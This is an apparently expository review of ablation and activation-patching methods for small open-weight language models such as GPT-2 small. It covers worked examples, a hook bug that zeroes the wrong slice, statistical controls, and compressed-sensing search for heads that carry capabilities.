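# Large-scale ablation studies of small open-weight language models: methods and pitfalls

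## Language models, their parts, and what it means to switch one off

In an ablation study of a language model, researchers switch off one part of the trained model, run the rest as before, and measure how much worse the model does at some task. They try to infer from the size of the drop what the part was for. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs. The field exists because, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that come out of it.

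Much of this work uses small open-weight models. A model is open-weight if its developer has published its weights (also called parameters), the learned numbers that determine what it computes. Anyone can then run the model and change its computation partway through. Small models have roughly 70 million to 8 billion parameters. With modest hardware, a researcher can switch off every attention head in a model of that size one at a time, then pairs of heads, then random sets for comparison.

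### From tokens to logits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities.

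The correct continuation of the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", and a plausible wrong one is "John". The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 means the model rates "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

Between tokens and logits sits a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Ablation work mostly follows the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave of it. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which in GPT-2 small is 768 numbers long. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token (GPT-2 also adds one for its position). Every layer then computes something from the stream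 and adds the result back in. A layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and in a slightly condensed version of the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the update is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{H} a_{\ell,i} + m_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell,i}$ is the output of head $i$ in that layer, $H$ is the number of heads and $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP. After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by one more matrix to get the logits. The final vector is therefore the embedding plus a long sum with one term for each head and each MLP, and switching off a part means changing its term. Other terms then move too, since later layers compute their outputs from a stream that has changed.

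Attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes three short vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at this and all earlier positions, and softmax turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a high weight. The head then uses the weights to average the values. In GPT-2 small, this average is a vector $r_i$ of 64 numbers, which a matrix turns into the 768 numbers that go into the stream.

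That last matrix, the output projection, causes trouble in practice. GPT-2's code does not apply it head by head. It lays the twelve short results of a layer end to end and multiplies once by a single matrix $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues showed that the outcome is the same as if each head had its own block of the matrix:

$$W_O\,[r_1; r_2; \dots; r_{12}] = \sum_{i=1}^{12} W_O^{(i)}\, r_i$$

The heads are therefore separable only before the multiplication. Afterwards, each of the 768 output numbers combines the outputs of all twelve heads. To switch off one head, the experimenter has to replace $r_i$ before the projection, as *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) and *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) both do.

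The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer vector, passes every entry through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the neurons. GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them per layer, or 36,864 in all. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention routes information between positions, while MLPs transform it and retrieve facts.

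The order in which a layer runs its attention heads and MLP affects what an ablation changes. GPT-2 runs the MLP after the attention heads, so removing a head changes the input to that layer's MLP. Pythia, a family of research models described below, runs them in parallel, so removing a head affects MLPs only from the next layer on.

A component is any part of the model that an experimenter can switch off separately. Heads, MLPs and neurons are components, and so is a direction in activation space, meaning a particular combination of entries in an activation vector. These units come from the architecture, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that they may not match the natural divisions of the computation, since single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things.

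### Ablation, patching, damage and faithfulness

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current prompt, then runs the rest of the model. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on some other prompt. The choice of replacement can change the result considerably.

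Write $s(x)$ for the score of the intact model on prompt $x$, and $s(x;\, c \leftarrow v)$ for its score when the value $v$ replaces the output of component $c$. The damage is the average difference:

$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\, s(x) - s(x;\, c \leftarrow v) \,\big]$$

The score might be accuracy, the logit difference, or the log-probability of the right answer, which is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Positive damage means the ablation lowers the score, but damage can also be negative. For example, *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* searches for small sets of heads, typically three, whose removal improves a model's score. Sign conventions differ between papers, and this one counts an improvement as positive, the reverse of the convention here.

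Activation patching uses the same operation, but sets $v$ to the component's output on one specific other prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome".

1. Run the model on a matched prompt, "The Louvre is in", and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's output with the saved one.
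3. See how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

The Colosseum prompt is in English, states a fact about a location, and concerns a particular landmark. Ablating a component can hurt the model's answer by removing any of this information. Patching from the Louvre prompt changes only the landmark, and patching from an Italian version would change only the language. A counterfactual prompt is a matched prompt that alters the feature under study so that the right answer changes or disappears.

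Patching also works in two directions. Copying activations from the altered prompt into the original run tests which components are necessary for the behaviour, and copying them from the original into the altered run tests which are sufficient to restore it. The two tests can identify different components. Papers use the terms inconsistently, so a reader learns more from what replaced the component than from the name of the procedure. Heimersheim and Nanda use "resample ablation" as another name for patching from the altered prompt into the original run, and Barez and colleagues count zero and mean replacement as activation patching.

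Faithfulness turns the experiment around. Instead of removing one component and keeping the rest, the researcher keeps a small set and ablates everything outside it. The set, with its connections, is a circuit if the claim is that it carries out the task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured faithfulness as the gap

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

where $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the whole model and $F(C)$ that of the circuit alone. For their circuit in GPT-2 small the gap was 0.46 against a full score of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. Barez and colleagues prefer the ratio $F(C)/F(M)$, which they call a sufficiency score and which would be 0.87 here. On Wang and colleagues' measure low is good, and on the ratio high is good. "Everything outside" also needs a qualification in this case, because Wang and colleagues ablated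 only attention heads and left every MLP running.

### Two standard tasks

The sentence about Mary and John is an example of indirect object identification (IOI), the task in Wang and colleagues' paper. Each sentence introduces two names and repeats one as the subject of the second clause, and the model should end the sentence with the other. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean difference of 3.56. For counterfactual prompts, they kept the templates but used three unrelated names, so no single name was the right answer.

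A person could solve the task by listing the names so far, crossing out the one that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small does much the same, using 26 attention heads of seven types. They write head 6 of layer 9 as 9.6, counting from zero.

- Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the position right after it.
- Duplicate token heads, working at the second "John", attend to the first one and mark the name as a repeat.
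- Induction heads produce the same mark by another route, using what the previous token heads wrote.
- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10; S is for subject) carry the mark to the end of the prompt and steer the name mover heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.
- Negative name mover heads (10.7, 11.10) lower the logit of the name they attend to.
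- Backup name mover heads, eight in number, take over the copying if the name mover heads are gone.

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. The paper gives the circuit's size as 1.1% because it counts pairs of a head and a token position.

Induction is the simpler of the two tasks. The prompt contains A followed by B, A appears again later, and the model should continue with B. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a two-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs. A previous-token head in the first layer records, at B's position, that the preceding token was A. When A appears again, an induction head in the second layer attends to the position with that record and copies B to the output. The induction head depends on the previous-token head's output, so induction heads form only in models with at least two attention layers.

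*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) uses a typical version of the test, in which the prompt contains four common words, a full stop, and then the first three words again. GPT-2 small predicts the fourth word 99.5% of the time. Other researchers repeat sequences of random tokens, so that only the repetition can help the model predict the next token. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) scores heads by how strongly they attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token. The five highest-scoring heads in GPT-2 small are all in layers 5 to 7.

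### Why small models, and which ones

Researchers need a model's weights to ablate its parts. If a company sells access to a model only through a web interface, customers can send prompts and read answers, but they can't replace the output of an attention head partway through the computation.

The other reason to use small models is that ablating them takes less computation. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing each one alone on 200 prompts takes 28,800 prompt evaluations. It has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which make more than half a million pairs, and each run takes far more computation. Huang's whole study of GPT-2 small, which ablated every head on both of its tasks, took 199 seconds on one computer without a graphics processor.

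| Model | Developer | Parameters | Layers × heads per layer | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | OpenAI | 124 million | 12 × 12 | 144 |
| Pythia 70M | EleutherAI | 70 million | 6 × 8 | 48 |
| Pythia 410M | EleutherAI | 410 million | 24 × 16 | 384 |
| Pythia 1B | EleutherAI | 1.0 billion | 16 × 8 | 128 |
| Pythia 2.8B | EleutherAI | 2.8 billion | 32 × 32 | 1,024 |
| OLMo 1B | Allen Institute for AI | 1.2 billion | 16 × 16 | 256 |
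| Llama-3.2-1B | Meta | 1.2 billion | 16 × 32 | 512 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Google | 2.6 billion | 26 × 8 | 208 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 7.6 billion | 28 × 28 | 784 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | 8.0 billion | 32 × 32 | 1,024 |

The number of heads does not closely track the number of parameters. Pythia 1B has more parameters than GPT-2 small but fewer heads, so ablating five heads removes a larger share of the heads in Pythia 1B.

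Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the Pythia models for this kind of research. They trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same public data in the same order, and released 154 snapshots of each from different points in training. Researchers can use these to study when in training a head acquired its role, or whether the role depends on model size. OLMo also comes with its training data and intermediate snapshots.

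GPT-2 small is still in heavy use seven years after its release. In October 2026, *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* called it the canonical platform for the field because researchers can check a new method against a known answer, the IOI circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses it the same way, for IOI and two other tasks. *The price of knowing how a network computes*, from November, adds five models of the same design, trained at Stanford with one recipe but different random seeds. Comparing them can show whether a result is an accident of one training run.

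Newer models usually appear beside GPT-2 small or in studies of harder tasks. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) ablates parts of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removes heads from Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion, because it needs models that can do school mathematics and write code. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) patches Gemma-4-E4B-it, a recent small model. Pythia remains the usual choice for comparing sizes, as in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which uses five models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Much of what researchers believe about language models still comes from a few old ones. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of interpretability work on syntax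 up to July 2025, traced 62% of the results in its database to four models, including GPT-2.

### From brain lesions to pruned heads

The word "ablation" and the reasoning behind it come from physiology. In the 1820s Pierre Flourens removed parts of the brains of living animals and observed which abilities they lost. In 1861 Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had been almost unable to speak, found damage in the left frontal lobe, and argued that the region served speech. Neuroscientists have debated since then how much one can infer about the function of missing tissue from the ability that was lost.

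Researchers took up ablation in language models partly because they were disappointed with an easier method, reading attention weights. According to Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, researchers first treated these weights as explanations, assuming that a token with a high weight must matter to the answer. Several studies then found that very different attention patterns could produce the same prediction, and researchers turned to removing heads and measuring the result.

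Two papers from 2019 set the pattern for later ablation studies, though neither studied a model like GPT-2 that continues text. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed attention heads in an English–French translation model and in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. The intact translation model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Its encoder, the half that processes the source sentence, has 96 self-attention heads. Removing these one at a time made a statistically significant difference to the score in only 8 cases, and in half of those the score rose. When Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively, least important first, they could take out about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable loss. Beyond that, performance fell sharply.

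Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, got much further with an English–Russian translation model. They removed 38 of its 48 encoder heads for a loss of 0.15 BLEU, and on film subtitles 44 of 48 for a loss of 0.25. Their method gave each head a learned gate and penalised open gates, and the encoder went on training while the gates closed. The surviving heads could therefore adapt to the loss of the others, which Michel and colleagues' frozen models could not do, so the higher numbers do not show that 38 heads were idle in the original model. The last heads to go were those with a recognisable job, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a verb's subject. (Kadem and Zheng report the heads that attend to neighbouring words as among the least important, which is the reverse of what the 2019 paper found.)

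*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) has since reproduced the general pattern theoretically in a simplified attention model. When the model has $H$ heads and $F$ hidden features to pick up, close to $H - F$ heads can be removed without significant loss, leaving about one head per feature.

### Damage in two units

Suppose a researcher ablates two heads, A and B, one at a time, on four IOI prompts. Each entry is an invented logit difference, and the model counts as right when the difference is above zero.

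| | Intact | Head A ablated | Head B ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Prompt 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Prompt 3 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Prompt 4 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Mean logit difference | 3.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 75% | 100% |

Switching off head A lowers the logit difference by 2.25, from 3.5 to 1.25, and accuracy by 25 percentage points. All of the accuracy loss comes from prompt 4, where the intact model's logit difference was smallest. Switching off head B lowers the logit difference by 1.0 and leaves accuracy unchanged, even though the odds of the right name against the wrong one fall by a factor of about 2.7 on every prompt.

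## How a head-ablation study is run, from code to held-out test

The outcome of an ablation study depends on other choices besides the score. Huang's study of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small is a good one to follow from start to finish because Huang tested several of these choices. One test came about because Huang, while auditing an existing program for switching off attention heads, found that it ran without errors but switched off something else.

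### Task and prompts

The target task is induction. Each prompt consists of four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the correct answer is the fourth word. Huang generated 200 of these prompts from a list of common English words that GPT-2 represents as one token each, so every prompt is eight tokens long and has a one-token answer. Before measuring any head, Huang split the prompts into a discovery set of 100, used only to choose heads, and a held-out set of 100, used only to test the chosen heads.

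In a second task, the model adds two numbers between 1 and 20, given in the form "Q: 7+12=". This task is not used to choose heads, only to check whether the heads that matter for copying are specific to copying.

GPT-2's tokenizer sometimes merges the end of a question and the start of its answer into one token, which would shift the position where the program reads the score. The program therefore replaces any example in which adding the answer changes the question's tokens with a newly generated one.

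### Where the code intervenes

Researchers usually ablate a head with a hook, a small function attached to one module of the model. The hook runs whenever the module runs and can overwrite its input or output. The program that Huang audited had its hook on the output of the whole attention block. To "zero head $h$", it set 64 consecutive entries of that output to zero, starting at entry $64h$.

Those 64 entries belong to head $h$ only before the output projection. It is easy to take the slice after the projection by mistake, because the vector has 768 entries on both sides and the code runs either way.

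A layer with two heads shows the difference. Let each head's result be a single number, 3 for head A and 2 for head B, and let the stream have two entries:

$$W_O\begin{bmatrix} r_A \\ r_B\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 2 & -1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 3 \\ 2\end{bmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} 3 \\ 6\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{from A}} + \underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} 8 \\ -2\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{from B}} = \begin{bmatrix} 11 \\ 4\end{bmatrix}$$

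The correct way to ablate head A is to set $r_A$ to 0 before the multiplication. The layer then outputs $(8, -2)$, which is head B's contribution. The faulty hook runs after the multiplication, when the output is $(11, 4)$, and zeroes the first entry, which gives $(0, 4)$. This removes 3 units that came from A and 8 that came from B, and leaves A's contribution to the second entry in place. The two methods would agree only if each head wrote only to its own entries of the stream, which isn't the case with a trained projection matrix. In GPT-2 small, the faulty hook deletes what all twelve heads wrote to 64 entries and keeps what the chosen head wrote to the other 704.

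Huang's corrected version puts the hook on the input of the projection, as does *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026). Some researchers define a head's output as the vector before its block of the projection matrix is applied, and others as the vector after. Zeroing has the same effect under either definition, since any matrix times a zero vector is zero, but the measured size of a head's output can differ. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) used output size to pick out idle heads and found that both definitions allowed a comparable share of heads to be removed.

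*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) takes the width of a head's slice from the model's own settings. Dividing the stream's width by the number of heads works for GPT-2 but gives the wrong answer for some newer architectures. In many newer models, several heads also share one set of keys and values. Zeroing one head's result leaves the other heads in its group intact, but zeroing the shared values would remove the whole group.

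To measure the bug's effect, Huang ran both versions over all 144 heads on the discovery set. The two lists of damages had a Pearson correlation of 0.057, where 1 means perfect linear agreement and 0 means no linear relation. No head was among the five most damaging on both lists. The two versions differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head, about twice the average damage across all heads (about 0.03 nats). This comparison is more telling than Huang's, which is with the most important heads. Their damage is 0.412 nats, so the error is only about a sixth of it.

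The faulty program also produces a ranking of heads, so its results alone would not have revealed the error. Huang now runs automatic tests before the experiment to confirm that the hook zeroes the chosen head's slice of the projection input and leaves the rest of that input unchanged, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

### A score with room to move

Huang scored each answer by accuracy and by log-probability. An answer counts as accurate if the right token has the highest logit.

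GPT-2 small gets 199 of the 200 copying prompts right (99.5%) and 0.0% of the sums. Accuracy on the sums is already at the floor, so no ablation can lower it, and every head looks irrelevant by this measure. A severe ablation would still lower the near-ceiling accuracy on copying, but a moderate one may not, because the right word can lose much of its probability and still be the most likely.

Log-probability doesn't have this problem. Its average on the copying task is −0.83 nats, so the model typically gives the right word a probability of about 44%. On the sums the average is −7.44 nats, a probability of roughly 1 in 1,700. Both averages can still go up or down, so Huang chose and tested heads by log-probability alone.

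### The sweep, the selection and the held-out test

For each of the 144 heads in turn, the sweep zeroes the head's result, runs all the prompts through the model in one batch, and records the damage in log-probability. On the discovery set, the damage was largest for heads 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0 (0.10 is head 10 of layer 0).

Some of the 144 heads will rank high partly because these particular prompts happen to suit them, so the damage that put a head in the top five is likely to overstate its importance. Huang therefore measured the five again on the held-out set, where their average damage was 0.412 nats (95% confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474). The rank correlation between the two halves over all 144 heads was 0.974, so luck played little part in the ranking.

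This figure is an average over five ablations. Huang switched off each of the five heads separately, never all together. Switching off one head lowers the typical probability of the right word from about 44% to about 29%.

To find out whether 0.412 nats is a lot, Huang built two controls:

- The random control draws five heads from all 144 and averages their damages. Over 1,000 draws the mean was 0.029 nats, and the middle 90% of draws ran from −0.033 to 0.113.
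- The layer-matched control draws heads from the same layers as the selected ones. That means three from the other nine heads of layer 0, one from the rest of layer 1 and one from the rest of layer 11. The mean was 0.051 nats, and the middle 90% ran from 0.001 to 0.098.

The layer-matched control leaves out the selected heads so that none of them ends up in its own comparison group. It also never picks the same head twice in one draw, which keeps one strong head from filling several places. Both controls reuse the damages from the sweep, so they need no further runs of the model.

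Huang turned each comparison into a p-value by counting the draws that did at least as much damage as the selected heads. If $k$ of $B$ draws do, then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

None of the 1,000 random draws reached 0.412 nats, and none of the layer-matched draws did either, so $p = 1/1001$, or about 0.001, in both cases. (What such a p-value can support when a researcher has looked at many heads is a question for the statistical view of ablation.)

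### Does the damage concern copying in particular?

Ablating a head can hurt copying because the head helps with copying specifically or because nearly everything the model does depends on it. Huang tried to separate these cases by subtracting the damage each head's ablation did on the sums from the damage it did on copying. The difference averaged 0.139 nats for the five selected heads and 0.011 for the 1,000 random sets. However, the random sets varied so much that 77 of them had a difference at least as large as that of the selected heads, which gives p = 0.078.

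That result is weak evidence at best. Huang had committed in advance to repeating the test once, with 500 prompts per task, and to reporting the result regardless. In the repeat, ablating the selected heads again damaged copying far more than either control did, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274.

Ablating the selected heads raises the loss on copying by 0.412 nats, which is 0.139 more than it raises the loss on the sums. The increase on the sums is therefore 0.273 nats, two-thirds as large. Ablating random heads raises the loss on the sums by only about 0.02 nats. So the selected heads are unusually important on a task that has nothing to do with copying and that the model can't do.

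The sums are an odd choice of control because GPT-2 small never gets one right, so there may be no arithmetic in the model for a head to support. A lower log-probability for "19" after "7+12=" may only mean that the ablation made numbers in general less likely. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* instead measures the loss on ordinary text, meaning the average negative log-probability of the next token. Ablating four selected heads together cut accuracy on the target task from 84.3% to 15.1% and raised the text loss by 0.117. Ablating four other heads from the same layer raised the text loss by nearly as much, 0.096, but left task accuracy at 84.7%. Since the general damage was similar in both cases, it can't explain the drop in task accuracy.

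Huang then ran the same procedure on DistilGPT2, a six-layer model with 72 heads trained to imitate GPT-2. This time the specificity test succeeded.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on copying | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy on sums | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correlation of faulty and correct method | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Held-out damage, selected heads (nats) | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Held-out damage, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
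| Held-out damage, layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Copying damage minus sums damage, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| The same difference, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for specificity | 0.078 | 0.001 |

In DistilGPT2, ablating the selected heads (0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 3.2 and 5.0) raised the loss on the sums by only about 0.09 nats, compared with 0.586 for copying. The bug, the floor and the advantage over both controls appeared in both models, but the near-ceiling result on copying and the answer on specificity differed, even though the tasks and code were the same.

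### The selected heads are not the known induction heads

Four of the five heads that Huang selected in GPT-2 small are in layers 0 and 1, and the fifth is in the last layer. This is strange for a copying task. An induction head depends on the output of a head in an earlier layer, so none can be in layer 0, and other researchers have repeatedly found GPT-2 small's induction heads in the middle layers.

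Their methods differ. Wang and colleagues traced heads backwards from the answer on the IOI task, then checked two of them on repeated random tokens. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes inspecting all 144 heads by hand, using a second network trained to split the attention output into readable features. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* score heads by their behaviour.

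| Source | Heads listed for induction or, for Huang, selected on copying |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 5.5, 6.9; less clearly 5.8, 5.9 |
| *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* | 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2, 7.10 |
| *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* | 5.0, 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2, 7.10 |
| *The Communication Map of a Transformer* | 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2, 7.10 |
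| Huang | 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3, 11.0 |

The published lists all include heads 5.5 and 6.9 and largely overlap on the rest. None includes any of Huang's five heads. Only one of those five, 0.10, is in the IOI circuit, and Wang and colleagues call it a "fuzzy" duplicate token head. On ordinary text it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to an earlier copy.

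One explanation is that the early heads prepare the input for the rest of the model, so damage to them affects every task. The 0.273 nats on the sums supports this. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* gives some independent support, finding, based on the weights, that layers 0 and 1 consist mostly of heads whose output many later heads read. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports an extreme case in a four-layer model with four heads per layer. Once that model had learned its task, zeroing any head in the first layer raised the loss by 3.1 to 3.7 nats.

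But in GPT-2 small, most of the heads in Huang's layer-matched control also come from layer 0, and ablating them does little more damage than ablating heads from elsewhere. The explanation must therefore lie in a few particular early heads, and it is unclear why they matter so much. Part of the damage may come from replacing their outputs with zero, since zeroing a head with a large constant output changes the activations a lot, even if the head carries no information about the prompt.

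A sweep that removes one head at a time undervalues any head whose work others can do, which would explain why the induction heads are missing from the top five. GPT-2 small has at least five heads that do induction. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports switching off five of them together, replacing each head's output with its average instead of zero. This removed 60.8% of the benefit the model gets from seeing a sequence a second time, compared with 0.5% for matched random heads, and raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.09 nats. Huang's heads did not show this combination of a large effect on copying and a small effect elsewhere.

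Huang claims only that ablating the selected heads has an effect that holds up on new prompts and exceeds matched controls, not that the heads perform induction. Huang ranks this below showing that the effect is specific to the task, and further below showing what the heads compute. That seems right. The heads at the top of a single-head ranking are those whose ablation hurts the model's performance most, and a researcher looking for the heads that carry out a task will need other evidence to find them.

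### What to write down

Two researchers can both report that they "ablated head 5.5" and have done different things, so a study should record at least the following.

The report should say which quantity the code replaced. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses "mean-ablate" to mean making a head attend equally to every token so far. The head still outputs the average of the values in the current prompt, so its output still carries information about that prompt. This is therefore not an ablation under the definition used here.

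The result also depends on whether later heads can react to the ablation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) distinguishes full ablation, which lets everything downstream react, from pattern-preserving ablation, which records the intact model's attention weights and forces later heads to use them. Pattern-preserving ablation misses any effect a head has on where later heads attend. A previous-token head helps induction through this effect, so the method could make it look useless. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), the two methods gave similar results, but they may not on another task.

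*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* zeroes heads at every token position but patches them only at the last one. The difference is large for a head that acts in the middle of the prompt, because later layers will already have used its output by the time the model reaches the last position.

**Metric.** A study should state whether it measures accuracy or log-probability, and report the intact model's score so that readers can tell whether it is near the floor or ceiling. If the score is a difference between two losses, the study should report both, since a change in either can shrink the difference.

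The **prompt set** covers the templates, word lists, random seeds and the split between discovery and held-out prompts. These choices can affect which heads stand out. Wang and colleagues found head 0.10 with sentences about people, but it did not stand out in their test on random tokens.

**Precision.** Larger models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Logits can easily be that large, and ablating a head in Huang's sweep did only 0.029 nats of damage on average. Averaging over prompts removes some of the rounding error, but small damages measured in bfloat16 may still be unreliable. Precision is the one item here that Huang's paper does not state.

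**Software version.** Huang gives the versions of both main libraries, and repeat runs reproduced every saved result exactly, apart from the time stamps. The choice of library can change what zeroing a head removes. GPT-2's heads add a fixed bias to their values, and because attention weights sum to one, this bias passes unchanged into the head's output on every prompt. In Hugging Face's transformers library, which Huang used, zeroing the head also removes the bias. By default, version 2 of TransformerLens, an interpretability library, moves the bias from the heads into the layer's shared output when it loads the model. Zeroing the same head then leaves the bias in place, so the measured damage can differ even when the weights come from the same file.

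## The view that a few attention heads carry a capability

Removing Huang's five heads from GPT-2 small damages sums two-thirds as much as it damages copying, so those heads are a poor candidate for where the model does its copying. To locate an ability, a researcher needs to find a removal that ruins that ability and leaves the others roughly as they were. Neurologists reason this way about a patient who can no longer speak but still understands speech. A general injury would have affected both abilities, so speaking must have depended on the damaged tissue in a way that understanding did not.

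In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Anna Bair and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for small sets of attention heads that carry particular abilities in six instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 512 to 1,920 heads each. They studied mathematics, tested mainly on the school word problems of GSM8K; programming, tested on the short Python exercises of MBPP; swearing; and rhyming. To see what else an ablation broke, they averaged accuracy on four general tests that ask a model to choose between given answers: HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC Challenge and MMLU.

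### Finding the heads with random masks

The obvious method for choosing five heads is greedy search. The researcher ablates each head alone, selects the one whose ablation lowers accuracy the most, and repeats the round with the selected heads ablated until five have been selected. In Llama-3.1-8B this takes 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 evaluations, each of which runs an ablated model on a whole set of questions. A one-shot version ranks the heads after the first round and takes the top five, which requires 1,024 evaluations.

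Bair and colleagues needed far fewer because they never tested a head alone:

1. Take 100 questions from the target dataset.
2. Draw a mask, which is a random selection of 1% to 5% of the heads, and zero all of those heads at once.
3. Record the model's accuracy on the questions.
4. Repeat with 100 or more masks, arranged so that each head is off about equally often.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts accuracy from which heads were off.
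6. Ablate the five heads with the largest estimated damage together, and measure accuracy on the full datasets.

With 100 accuracies and 1,024 unknown damages, an ordinary regression has infinitely many perfect solutions. The Lasso, a regression with a penalty on the total size of its estimates, chooses among them. With damage counted as positive, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(y_i-\beta_0+\sum_{j}\Phi_{ij}\,d_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j |d_j|$$

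where $y_i$ is the accuracy under mask $i$, $M$ is the number of masks, $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with nothing ablated, $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if mask $i$ switches off head $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $d_j$ is the estimated damage of head $j$. The second term makes every non-zero estimate costly, so most estimates end at exactly zero. That is a sensible preference if only a few heads matter to the task. The regression also assumes that the damages of separate heads add up, which is a question of its own.

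A model with six heads, A to F, is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose it scores 80% intact, and each of four masks switches off three heads:

| Mask | Heads off | Accuracy | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 50% | 30 |
| 2 | A, D, E | 80% | 0 |
| 3 | B, D, F | 50% | 30 |
| 4 | C, E, F | 80% | 0 |

Accuracy fell under masks 1 and 3, and B is the only head in both. A damage of 30 for B and zero for the other heads fits all four results. So does a damage of 10 for A, 20 for B, 10 for F and −10 for E. The Lasso returns the first solution because its absolute values sum to 30, compared with 50 for the second.

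If E also matters, with a damage of 10, the four damages become 30, 10, 30 and 10. The true solution (B 30, E 10) and a false one (A 10, B 20, F 10) both sum to 40, so the Lasso can't tell them apart. A fifth mask with only B and E off would distinguish them, because the damage would be 40 under the true solution and 20 under the false one. The number of masks needed rises with the number of important heads. According to the theory behind the method, it is proportional to $k\log(N/k)$ for $k$ important heads out of $N$, so it grows slowly with the size of the model. For five important heads out of 1,024, that is about 27 times an unknown constant.

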